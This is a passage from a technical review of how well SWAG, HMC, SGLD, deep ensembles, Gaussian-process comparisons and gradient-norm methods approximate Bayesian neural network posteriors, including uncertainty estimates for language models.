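where z₁ contains D standard Gaussian numbers and z₂ contains K. The computation is proportional to K·D.

SWAG adds almost nothing to training time. In the main experiments, Maddox and colleagues trained each network for 300 passes through the data and started recording weights after the 160th. SWAG adds more to memory use because it stores K + 2 vectors as large as the network (22 for K = 20), though these need not be on the GPU. Prediction takes 30 times the usual computation. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals using averages over the data, also need new averages for every set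 of weights drawn.

SWAG's covariance formula halves V and QQᵀ/(K−1) before adding them because each already contains the full variance of every weight. But only QQᵀ/(K−1) contains covariances between weights, so SWAG halves those on average. If the iterates of two weights have a correlation of 0.9, SWAG's Gaussian gives them a correlation of about 0.45.

SWAG also doesn't correct the spread of the iterates, which still depends on the step size. In the running example, it would give both parameters a standard deviation of about 0.0139 at the KL-optimal step size. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the step size by performance on held-out data, but that performance only loosely determines the variances. When they rescaled the covariance for an image classifier, the usual factor of ½ and a factor of ¼ gave the best predictions, so halving every variance made little difference.

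Maddox and colleagues also tested the assumptions behind the step-size formula of Mandt and colleagues. For two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the formula gave step sizes of roughly 1 to 4, whereas people normally use 0.1 or 0.01. The total gradient noise was nearly constant late in training, as the theory requires, but the loss didn't curve upwards in every direction. In one trained network, the Hessian's eigenvalues ranged from −272 to 3,580. Maddox and colleagues suggest replacing D in the formula with an effective number of parameters, which would also suit a singular model.

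Still, the iterates carry some information about the posterior's shape. The loss rose most slowly along the directions in which SWAG's variance was largest. In a toy problem in the paper, SGD recovers the right Gaussian, but the gradient noise there is equal in all directions, which is the special case where plain SGD gives the right shape. The 140 recorded sets of weights can span at most 140 directions in a space with far more dimensions, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along a random direction.

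### Good calibration without a good posterior

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Maddox and colleagues reported these errors on CIFAR-100, here in percentage points:

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | WideResNet-28x10 |
|---|---|---|---|
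| SGD | 18.7 | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| SWAG, diagonal only | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| SWAG | 4.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Laplace, factored by layer | 7.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| SGLD | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

SWAG is much better calibrated than an ordinary network, but *temperature scaling* does better still on two of the three networks. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, SWAG did better on two of three networks. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number after training to make all the network's predictions more or less confident, and it doesn't estimate uncertainty in the weights. Good calibration is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the posterior. The diagonal version of SWAG, which uses a cruder covariance, was even better calibrated than the full version on PreResNet-164.

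SWAG has practical advantages over temperature scaling. It needs no validation data for calibration, and it still helped when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on images from a different collection. It also did well for the amount of training it used. On CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, one SWAG run had a lower average test loss than an ensemble of three separately trained networks, 0.660 against 0.692. An ensemble of five did better than SWAG, at 0.648.

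SWAG was only slightly better than ordinary SGD at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Maddox and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared how spread out its predictions were for known and unknown classes. The divergence between the two was 3.31 with SWAG and 3.14 with SGD, but SWAG needed 30 times as much computation to make predictions.

These results are dated. The networks are tiny compared with current models, and nobody at the time had a trustworthy posterior to check the results against.

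### What HMC found with 512 TPUs

Two years later, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to compute the posterior itself by running full-data HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Their main image classifier was a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, because it would have made the posterior density random.

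**A single HMC draw on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 gradients over the full data set.** That is as many passes through the data as 234 of the training runs that Maddox and colleagues used, while a draw in the running example takes about 5 passes. The draw took so many gradients because the posterior is much wider in some directions than in others, which required a long trajectory made of tiny steps. The prior gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.447, and each trajectory lasted π/2 times that, or 0.702, a quarter of the oscillation that the prior alone would produce. The steepest directions of the loss limited each leapfrog step to 0.00001, so each trajectory needed about 70,000 steps.

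Izmailov and colleagues kept 720 draws from three chains, which took more than 50 million passes. They then compared cheaper methods with the result in two ways. The first was how often a method chose the same label as HMC. The second was the total variation distance between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap:

| Method | Test accuracy | Same label as HMC | Total variation from HMC |
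|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the others | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, diagonal | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclic step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

SGHMC, a minibatch version of HMC, is essentially SGD with momentum and added noise. It matched HMC's accuracy, and SGLD nearly did. Even so, their predictions differed from HMC's on 7% to 9% of the images, while HMC chains differed from one another on 6%. The samplers with added noise therefore close most of the gap between a single network's predictive distribution and HMC's.

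SWAG is missing from the table because Izmailov and colleagues compared it with HMC only on small regression data sets. A separate test, which needs no HMC run, does include SWAG and checks whether a method updates consistently. Under Bayes' rule, updating on one half of the data and then on the other gives the same posterior as using all the data at once. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* (2025) found that SWAG, SGLD, the Laplace approximation and variational inference all failed this test and lost information from old data as new data arrived. This matters most for systems that learn continually, because a network that learns once and then only makes predictions never has to combine two updates.

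### Did the chains cover the posterior?

How well HMC serves as a reference depends on how well it covers the posterior. To check this, Izmailov and colleagues used the diagnostic R̂, which compares the variance of draws pooled from several chains with the average variance inside each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains sample the same distribution. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were exploring different regions of weight space.

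In the post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the paper's HMC chains did not sample the posterior properly. As he reads the paper, HMC generalised worse than SGD. This would be surprising from a correct sampler, because Bayesian updating is the best possible use of the data. He also thinks networks generalise well because simple functions take up far more of weight space than complex ones, which should help a correct sampler at least as much as SGD. He suspects that the chains jumped rapidly between basins and spent too much time in small ones, whose solutions generalise poorly. He says agreement between predictions cannot rule this out, because the posterior is a distribution over weights.

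On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate than both SGD (89.6% versus 83.4%) and the ensemble. It did worse than SGD only on artificially corrupted images. The guarantee that no method can beat Bayesian updating doesn't apply to corrupted images, because it assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. The guarantee also assumes that the prior is right, and a Gaussian prior on weights is chosen mainly for convenience.

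Bushnaq's proposed mechanism is doubtful as well. HMC's acceptance test leaves the posterior unchanged, so a chain that moved quickly between basins would soon divide its time among them in proportion to their probability. More likely, the chains move between basins too rarely, which is consistent with the large R̂ values for some weights.

His main doubt still stands, though, because several chains can agree and still miss the same region. The people who replied to his post agreed with him or asked for further reading, and none defended the paper. But Matthew Hoffman, who co-wrote it, had answered similar doubts in the thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* on a forum for Stan users. He wrote that he was "still not sure that anyone (including us)" had drawn an unbiased sample from such a posterior. He called the work a science experiment that made HMC for networks look much less hopeless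 than he had expected.

Hoffman compares the posterior of a large network to a shell of finely veined marble. Nearly all the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian prior lies in a thin shell around the origin, and the veins are the parts of that shell where the network gets almost every training example right. MCMC chains could be in different veins just because two hidden units had swapped places, which changes the weights but not the predictions. Hoffman says that if this were the whole problem, the chains' predictions would have mixed perfectly, but they didn't quite do so.

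He and another forum user also explain why a good R̂ for a weight is weak evidence of convergence. Weights that hardly affect the output follow the prior, so they look the same in every chain even if the chains are in different regions.

The HMC runs are still the strongest reference available for comparing predictions from a network of this kind. The 6% disagreement between chains is only a lower bound on their error, because it doesn't include error from regions that no chain has visited.

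### Why a weight's variance can reveal almost nothing

In the HMC runs, the spread of the weights was close to the prior's, as if the network had learned nothing. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, explain why with a network that multiplies its input by

w₁₁w₂₁ + w₁₂w₂₂ + … + w₁ₘw₂ₘ.

The network has 2m weights, but the data can determine only one number, the total β. Suppose that the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the data determine β exactly. Each weight then still has mean 0, and its variance differs from τ² only by a term of order 1/m². The data mainly affect the covariance between the two weights in each product, which is β/m. With β = 1 and m = 100, there are a hundred such covariances of 0.01, which add up to 1.

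A similar argument applies to larger networks, which have many directions in parameter space along which the likelihood is constant. In a Gaussian approximation, the posterior variance along these directions equals the prior variance.

SGD behaves very differently in these directions. A direction that changes no training output has a zero gradient for every example, apart from the prior term, which is the same for all of them. Minibatches therefore add no noise there. **Where the posterior is widest, SGD's iterates do not spread at all.**

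We can see the size of the error by adding a third parameter to the running example, with a prior standard deviation of 1 and no effect on the fit. Its posterior standard deviation is also 1. Under SGD, the parameter's long-run standard deviation is zero, although the pull towards zero is so weak that a displacement takes about 2,600 passes to shrink by a factor of e. Once the parameter had settled, SWAG would give a variance near zero. Changing the step size or minibatch size cannot fix this, and neither can a preconditioner unless noise is also added.

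Kobialka and colleagues checked their theory on small networks with up to 10 million draws from 10,000 separate chains. The distributions of the weights in the middle layers closely followed the prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much narrower. The weights were also correlated in intricate ways, so the data had still influenced the posterior.

Estimating predictions took far fewer draws than estimating weight distributions. The average log probability of the correct answers stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. This is encouraging if only predictions matter, although the score can level off at the wrong value if all the chains have the same bias.

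The wide, undetermined directions may also explain HMC's poor results on corrupted images. Suppose the third parameter multiplies an input that was zero throughout the training data, such as a pixel in an image's black border. The posterior for this weight is then as wide as the prior. If noise later changes the pixel to 0.5, predictions from different posterior draws vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a network trained with weight decay, this weight is near zero, so the pixel barely affects the prediction.

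*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging Under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to undetermined weights of this kind. It shows why ordinary training and many approximate methods avoid the problem, and proposes priors that make the exact posterior more robust. In this case, getting the weight variances wrong can improve the predictions.

### Is the exact posterior the right target?

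Wenzel and colleagues (2020) challenged the exact posterior more generally in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They sampled network posteriors carefully with MCMC and found that the averaged predictions were systematically worse than those of simpler methods, including plain SGD. Predictions improved when they sampled a *cold posterior*, the posterior raised to a power greater than one. In the running example, raising the posterior to the fourth power would halve the standard deviations to 0.005 and 0.025, as if every data point had been counted four times.

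If this *cold posterior effect* were general, a low-compute method that matched MCMC more closely could make worse predictions. Wenzel and colleagues drew that conclusion and questioned the value of more accurate approximations.

Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the cold posterior effect in their HMC runs. They attribute the effect largely to data augmentation, which they had left out. One possible reason is that a network may see hundreds of altered copies of each photograph, but the loss counts them as one observation. If the copies contain extra information, the posterior is too wide, and cooling narrows it.

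*Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for using sampling in deep learning, cites several later studies in attributing much of the effect to data augmentation and to the likelihoods used for classification. The standard likelihood allows for more label errors than carefully checked image collections contain, so it too can give each observation too little weight.

This evidence suggests that the cold posterior effect reflects a problem with the model more than with Bayesian inference. The posterior is the correct target for someone who needs weight variances under a stated prior and likelihood, and if it predicts badly, the prior or the likelihood should change. Tuning the temperature is reasonable for someone who only needs good predictions, but closeness to MCMC then no longer measures success.

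When SWAG users tune the step size or the covariance scale on held-out data, they are choosing something like a temperature, perhaps without noticing. The usual step sizes are at least ten times smaller than the formula of Mandt and colleagues gives, so by their theory SWAG already runs at a low temperature.

### Sampling becomes affordable

Sampling no longer has to take 70,248 gradients per draw. Sommer and Rügamer report that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling now takes roughly as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. The newer methods train several networks in parallel, then start a short chain from each one. Many also use minibatches and leave out the acceptance test.

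On a small regression problem about the noise of aircraft wings, a single chain of 1,000 draws predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units, so it was far smaller than most networks in use. For larger models, Sommer and Rügamer collect results from several papers. In this table, the score is the average log probability of the correct answer, so higher is better:

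| Network | Parameters | Comparison method | Its score | Score with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | SWA | −0.56 | −0.31 |

For the vision transformer, sampling raised the typical probability given to the correct label from 37% to 46%, but accuracy stayed at 77%. For the wide convolutional network, sampling reduced a measure of calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005. That comparison is with SWA, which produces a single averaged network, so it doesn't show that sampling is better than other ways of estimating uncertainty.

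These are strong results for prediction, from authors who advocate sampling. The results don't establish that the samples follow the posterior, because no comparison in the table uses an HMC reference. Sommer and Rügamer argue that leaving out the acceptance test usually causes less error than poor starting points and too few draws, and that the test would reject nearly every move in a large network. They also say each chain stays in a small part of the parameter space. That is acceptable for predictions, where 10 to 20 chains may be enough, but not for estimating the variance of a weight whose posterior is as wide as its prior.

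The ResNet-18 results are also limited by low accuracy. Sampling reached 91% and the ensemble 90%, while ordinary training of this network with data augmentation usually reaches about 95%. The results therefore don't show whether the advantage holds in the better training setup, where researchers first observed cold posteriors.

SWAG still takes less compute to train than these methods, since it needs one run and no added noise. But the main argument for it in 2019 was that sampling a large network was infeasible, which is no longer true for networks with tens of millions of weights.

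### Language models: a posterior over a few hundred numbers

Language models are still too large for most of these methods. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the 22 vectors that SWAG needs with K = 20 would fill about 308 gigabytes. Researchers therefore usually treat only a small set of fine-tuning weights as uncertain.

The standard way to fine-tune cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, AB. Only A and B are trained. (In this method A is an ordinary matrix, not the Hessian.) Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, freeze A and B as well and put a small square matrix R between them:

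W + ARB

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and R is 16 by 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix, while the new method trains 256. Dubovik and colleagues run SWAG or a Laplace approximation on only the entries of R. By default they compute A and B from the largest components of the original weights, but they also try cosine waves, random directions and a version that takes the training inputs into account.

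In tests on models up to LLaMA2-7B, calibration reportedly improved with few trainable parameters. A rank-2 covariance was often enough in the reduced space, though not in the original LoRA weights. Storing SWAG's past deviations therefore adds almost no overhead.

The resulting posterior treats the original model and both projection matrices as fixed, so it is a slice through the full posterior and gives only conditional variances. This is reasonable if the user only wants to know how well the fine-tuning data determine R, but it does not show what the original model failed to learn.

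Researchers have applied sampling to language models in the same restricted way. In one experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite, they used SGHMC to fine-tune 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3. This made the uncertainty estimates more useful for detecting text unlike the training data. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random unfamiliar example above a random familiar one, rose from 0.80 with SGD to 0.95. But the model got worse at predicting English text, where its loss rose from 4.20 to 4.40.

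### Uncertainty from a single gradient

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, avoid both sampling and further training. Let g be the gradient of a predicted probability with respect to the weights. If the weights have covariance Σ and vary only a little, the prediction has a variance of about

gᵀΣg.

Grünefeld and colleagues assume that Σ is a multiple of the identity, which leaves |g|², the squared length of the gradient. Computing this for a trained model takes one forward and one backward pass.

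Plain SGD also produces equal spread in every direction when the model is well specified. The gradient norm therefore ranks predictions as SGD's iterates would, but doesn't require running SGD. It has the same weakness. In the running example, suppose one input has a value of 1 for the first feature and another has a value of 0.2 for the second. The posterior variance is 0.0001 for both predictions, but the gradient norm implies 25 times as much variance for the first as for the second.

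Grünefeld and colleagues checked their estimates against HMC on small synthetic problems. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods order all predictions identically:

| Problem | Rank correlation with HMC |
|---|---|
| Two classes: linear, XOR, rings | 0.99, 0.68, 0.44 |
| Several classes: clusters, spirals, rings | 0.97, 0.91, 0.97 |
| Regression: linear, nonlinear | 0.99, 0.81 |

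The Laplace approximation was hardly better in classification, but it reached 0.97 in nonlinear regression, so the assumption of equal spread caused most of the error there.

Accuracy also depended on model size. On one ring-shaped problem, the correlation was high for the smallest networks, fell for medium ones, and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. This fits the finding that large networks keep the prior's equal spread in most directions. Still, a prediction's gradient may lie mainly in the few directions that the data determine, where the spread is unequal. For networks of up to about 100 million parameters, Grünefeld and colleagues used variational inference, itself a rough approximation, as the reference.

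One argument for ignoring the covariance is that estimating it from the wrong data can be worse. The training data of most language models are not public, so a Laplace approximation has to use other text. Grünefeld and colleagues simulated this with a small language model trained on newsgroup posts, estimating its curvature from one topic at a time. The resulting uncertainties had rank correlations of 0.920 to 0.962 with those estimated from all topics together, while the plain gradient norm, which ignores the covariance, reached 0.979. Single-topic estimates also understated the uncertainty on their own topic.

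Researchers tested whether uncertainty could identify wrong answers from four larger language models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the gradient norm alone had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Combining it with the spread of the model's predicted probabilities raised the AUROC to 0.63, compared with 0.55 for asking the model to judge its answer. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, the gradient norm was near chance at 0.52, and asking the model was best at 0.69. The gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives.

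An uncertainty estimate can be close to the posterior and still score poorly at detecting errors. If a model has learned a false statement from many documents, there may be little uncertainty in its weights even though its answer is wrong, and exact MCMC would also have difficulty detecting the error.

The gradient norm also has no absolute scale, because the assumption of equal spread does not specify how large the spread is. It can rank one model's predictions by uncertainty, but it cannot give a variance or a 95% interval, and its values are not comparable between models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the uncertainty estimates of three language models, and it did no better than chance on a fourth model.

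## Do separate training runs land where the posterior puts its probability?

Many of the estimates in the last section come from a single training run. With more compute, we can train the same network many times from different random starting weights and compare where the runs end. The resulting set of networks is called a *deep ensemble*, and its users average the networks' predictions as they would average predictions from posterior draws. The end points vary for different reasons than the weights within one long run do, so their spread can resemble the posterior where the spread of a long run does not.

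### What random starts add

The extra parameter from the last section has no effect on the fit, so its posterior standard deviation is the same as its prior standard deviation, 1. In one very long SGD run, its spread falls to zero. But if many runs start from values drawn from the prior and each lasts 300 passes, the end points still have a standard deviation of 0.89, because the pull towards zero has had little effect by then.

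For some models, separate training runs can give exact draws from the posterior. Suppose a linear model has more weights than data points, the data contain no noise, and the prior is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Gradient descent fits the data perfectly by changing the weights only in directions that affect the training predictions, and the weights keep their starting values in every other direction. If the starting values were drawn from the prior, each end point is an exact posterior draw. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, credit this idea, known as sample-then-optimise, to a 2017 paper by Matthews and colleagues.

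With noisy data and fewer parameters, the end points of separate runs don't match the posterior. In the running example, θ₁ and θ₂ each have a single best value. If the step size shrinks to zero by the end of training, every run ends at those values, so the end points have zero spread instead of 0.01 for θ₁ and 0.05 for θ₂.

Separate runs can also find minima that a single run would miss. In the earlier example with two equally deep minima, the wider one held five sixths of the posterior probability. If the loss is quadratic on each side and the runs start evenly spread between the two minima, five sixths of them end in the wider one, matching the posterior.

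This match is partly luck. If the log posterior at the wider minimum is 3 lower than at the narrow one, the wider minimum's share of the posterior falls to 20%, but 83% of the runs still end there. **The share of runs that reach a minimum depends on the size of the region that leads to it, and hardly at all on its depth.**

### Counting functions instead of weights

Mingard and colleagues largely avoided the problem of depth by considering only networks that classify every training example correctly. They also compared functions instead of weights. In their experiments, a function is the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs, usually 100. Two networks that give the same labels have the same function, even if their weights are completely different.

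They estimated two probabilities for each function:

- **The SGD probability** is the fraction of training runs that end at the function. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, usually stopping each run as soon as it made no errors on the training set.
- **The Bayesian probability** is the chance that randomly drawn weights produce the function, given that they make no errors on the training set. The prior is the distribution of the starting weights.

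One could find the Bayesian probability by repeatedly drawing random weights and discarding every network that makes a training error, but that would take far too long. Mingard and colleagues used a *Gaussian process* instead. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights have a joint Gaussian distribution, and for a squared-error loss, exact formulas update it on the training data. They drew outputs for the test inputs from the updated distribution, turned them into labels, and counted how often each function appeared. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation.

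All the tasks had two classes. The data were even and odd handwritten digits, two groups of clothing photographs, positive and negative film reviews, and a small set of ionosphere measurements. The networks were fully connected, convolutional or recurrent, and the optimisers were SGD and four adaptive variants.

In the main experiment, a fully connected network learned from 10,000 digit images. About 10³⁰ functions fit those images perfectly, one for each way of labelling the 100 test images. A few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling with a Gaussian process, and the two methods' probabilities for the same function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. A million samples from each method had 913 functions in common, which covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61%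 for the Gaussian process.

This agreement is less remarkable than the 10³⁰ possibilities suggest. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one probability per image. Two methods that misclassify each image about equally often will therefore also agree on the probabilities of most functions. The agreement mostly shows that SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same images. This is still useful, because the predictive distribution consists of these per-image probabilities.

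Comparing the functions that networks learn does not measure the variance of a weight, because a million networks can share a few hundred functions and still all have different sets of weights.

### Where the two probabilities differ

The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the training images. Test error rose to 13.4% for the trained networks but only 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. The other runs, about three quarters of the total, ended at functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample.

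They explain this by comparing two volumes of weight space. A function's Bayesian probability depends on the volume that produces it, while its SGD probability depends on the volume that leads to it during training. If the first volume varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary with it. Random labels reduce this variation, so other influences on training matter more. This is worrying for estimating uncertainty, because clean digit images leave little uncertainty to estimate, and the two probabilities stop matching when there is more.

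The training settings also affect which functions the runs find. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, average test error was 1.13% with minibatches of 32, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Multiplying the step size by four at a minibatch size of 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and gave the most common functions nearly the same probabilities as they had with minibatches of 128. This fits the earlier theory, in which the spread of SGD depends on the ratio of step size to minibatch size, ε/S, although that theory wasn't about Adam. The posterior doesn't depend on either setting, so at most one of these error rates can match the error rate under the posterior.

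### Does this make SGD Bayesian?

Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, defended the work in the comments on his forum post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. One reader complained that many of the plots showed large departures from equality and that the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. After a rough calculation, the reader accepted that the prior explains most of why networks generalise, though he didn't rule out a small contribution from SGD.

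That conclusion seems right for the question Mingard and colleagues were asking. The common functions are more than 20 orders of magnitude more probable than the average one, so a tenfold discrepancy is small by comparison. It is large for an error bar, though, because a labelling with a posterior probability of 2% could turn up in 20% of the training runs and the two figures would still count as agreeing.

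Skalse and another commenter also disagreed about the word "Bayesian". Skalse used it to mean that SGD finds functions with a probability roughly proportional to their volume in weight space. The other commenter said the title of an accompanying blog post, which called neural networks "fundamentally Bayesian", had led him to expect something very different. Skalse conceded that the wording could be mildly misleading, since the correspondence holds only for some distributions of starting weights. For instance, if every run starts with all weights at zero, SGD won't behave like a sampler with that distribution as its prior. An archived copy of the blog post is titled more cautiously, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*.

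Skalse's other exchanges were about the comparison between SGD and random sampling. SGD normally stops at the edge of the region with no training errors, while random sampling also covers the interior. Skalse replied that training for longer, which should move the weights further into that region, made little difference to the probabilities. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter called the Gaussian-process estimate "a fairly delicate affair" and doubted that it applied to real networks.

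A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post summarising the research, gave a reason for this doubt. Real networks learn *features*. For example, a unit in a middle layer may come to respond to cars. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the training data change only the distribution of the last layer's weights, so the middle layers learn nothing. If features matter for generalisation, the Gaussian process could match SGD on easy tasks but not on harder ones.

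Mingard replied that features let a narrow network represent functions that would otherwise need a much wider one, and that they needn't change which functions training favours. He called this a conjecture and said he would accept it only after a rigorous comparison between SGD and random sampling on the same finite network.

Izmailov and colleagues came closest to such a comparison because they ran HMC on a finite network, without using a Gaussian process. An ensemble of SGD networks agreed with HMC more often than a single SGD network did, but less often than a separate HMC chain did.

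### A temperature that varies from place to place

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a theory of why SGD's end points should be related to the posterior without matching it. The theory starts from how slowly the weights move late in training. An ordinary random walk needs four times as many steps to double its distance from its starting point. In two small language models that the researchers trained further, the distance grew roughly as the cube root of the number of steps, so doubling it took about eight times as many steps.

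They model this movement as diffusion through a porous material, in which dead ends and narrow channels slow the particles down. The model has two main quantities. The first is the local learning coefficient λ, the exponent from the earlier section that gives the volume of low-loss weights near a minimum. The second is the *spectral dimension* d, which describes how quickly SGD spreads through that volume. After t steps, the distance from the start is proportional to

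t^(d/(2λ)).

If SGD settles into a steady state, its density in a region where λ is constant is proportional to exp(−L/T), with

T = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d).

Here ξ is the length scale over which the theory averages out fine detail in the loss. SGD's density is a tempered posterior with a flat prior, except that the temperature varies from region to region with λ. SGD can therefore visit some regions more or less often than their posterior probability implies, depending on how easily it can reach and cross them. Raising SGD's density to the power N·T and multiplying by the prior recovers the posterior.

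Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this on networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 networks on the same 512 points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of SGLD samples. SGD favoured one cluster too strongly. After the correction for temperature, the KL divergence between the shares was only 0.009. If there were just two clusters, a divergence of this size could mean that one of them had 50% of the solutions under one method and 57% under the other.

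The match is close, but the test was easy to pass. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tried several values of ξ and chose the one that fitted best, and with only a few shares to match, adjusting one number can greatly improve the fit. The SGLD reference also depended on SGD, because they started it from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. If SGD had missed an important region, SGLD would probably have missed it too. The shares also don't measure how the weights vary inside a cluster.

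The theory needs noise of equal strength in every direction, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian. Their proof shows that a small enough step or a large enough minibatch brings the noise matrix arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity, but only because all its entries shrink towards zero. The ratios between the entries don't change. In the running example, the noise variance along θ₁ is 25 times that along θ₂ at every step size.

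The slow movement is also weak evidence for a porous landscape. In the ordinary Gaussian theory, the iterates stop spreading in a direction once they have settled in it, and they settle first in steep directions. The total distance therefore grows more slowly than the square root of time even when the loss is a simple quadratic bowl. The porous-landscape theory predicts that d is never larger than λ, but this doesn't help separate the two explanations. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d from the measured growth in distance, so the prediction only requires that the distance grow no faster than the square root of time.

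Finally, they say that diffusion is faster where λ is small. This follows from their formula when ξ is greater than 1, but they used ξ = 0.5, where the formula gives the opposite. The temperature is then 1 where λ = d and 4 where λ = 2d. The small divergence is interesting, but it doesn't yet support their explanation of it.

### Adding the missing noise to an ensemble

Instead of correcting the end points afterwards, we can change the training so that they become posterior draws. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, a paper that introduces a software library called posteriors, start from an equation that covers both training and sampling:

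dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

At T = 1/N the long-run distribution is the posterior. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the equation describes gradient descent. **Ordinary training is therefore the zero-temperature limit of a sampler**, and an ordinary ensemble is a set of samplers whose noise someone has switched off. To switch it back on, each member takes steps of the form

θ ← θ − ε·ĝ(θ) + √(2ε/N)·V,

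where V is a vector of standard Gaussian numbers. This is SGLD with a different way of writing the step size. Duffield and colleagues run many such chains in parallel and typically keep only the last set of weights from each. They show that SGD with momentum has a similar counterpart, SGHMC, but Adam doesn't fit the scheme, because it rescales each parameter separately.

In the running example with ε = 0.02 and minibatches of 100, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 per step. The end points have standard deviations of 0.014 along θ₁ and 0.051 along θ₂, close to the correct 0.01 and 0.05. Without the added noise, both would be 0.01. The excess along θ₁ comes from minibatch noise, which smaller steps would reduce. Each member also has to run long enough. A member that starts at a distance of 1 along θ₂ needs about 66 passes to bring the average remaining displacement below a tenth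 of a posterior standard deviation.

Duffield and colleagues point out that the added noise becomes very small when N is large, so an ordinary ensemble already approximates the posterior with a small bias. The bias may be small for predictions, but it isn't for standard deviations, because the posterior around each minimum narrows at the same rate as the noise shrinks. Leaving the noise out therefore removes the same fraction of the spread however large N is.

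The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely long runs with shrinking steps. In the earlier example with two minima, the wider one is 3 lower in log posterior and should hold 20% of the draws, but 83% of the runs end there. The added noise gives each run the right spread around its own minimum. To correct the shares, however, runs have to cross a barrier of 34 in log posterior to leave the wider minimum, which takes roughly e³⁴, or hundreds of trillions, of relaxation times. In practice, the starting points still determine how many runs end up in each minimum.

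Duffield and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a two-dimensional posterior that has two peaks. An ordinary ensemble finds both peaks but shows no spread around them. A single chain explores one peak well but rarely reaches the other. The noisy ensemble finds both peaks and shows the spread around each.

They then trained a network with 2.7 million parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The noisy ensemble had a slightly lower test loss than a single SGHMC chain. Its loss rose as they lowered the temperature towards zero, where the noisy ensemble becomes an ordinary one, so the noise improved the predictions. They repeated each method with five random seeds, but formed the five noisy ensembles by resampling from the same 35 chains, so the error bars for that method are probably too small.

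In the same experiment, cooling the posterior helped a lot with Gaussian approximations but only very slightly with SGHMC. Duffield and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect comes mostly from crude approximations. Data augmentation is another explanation, and both could contribute.

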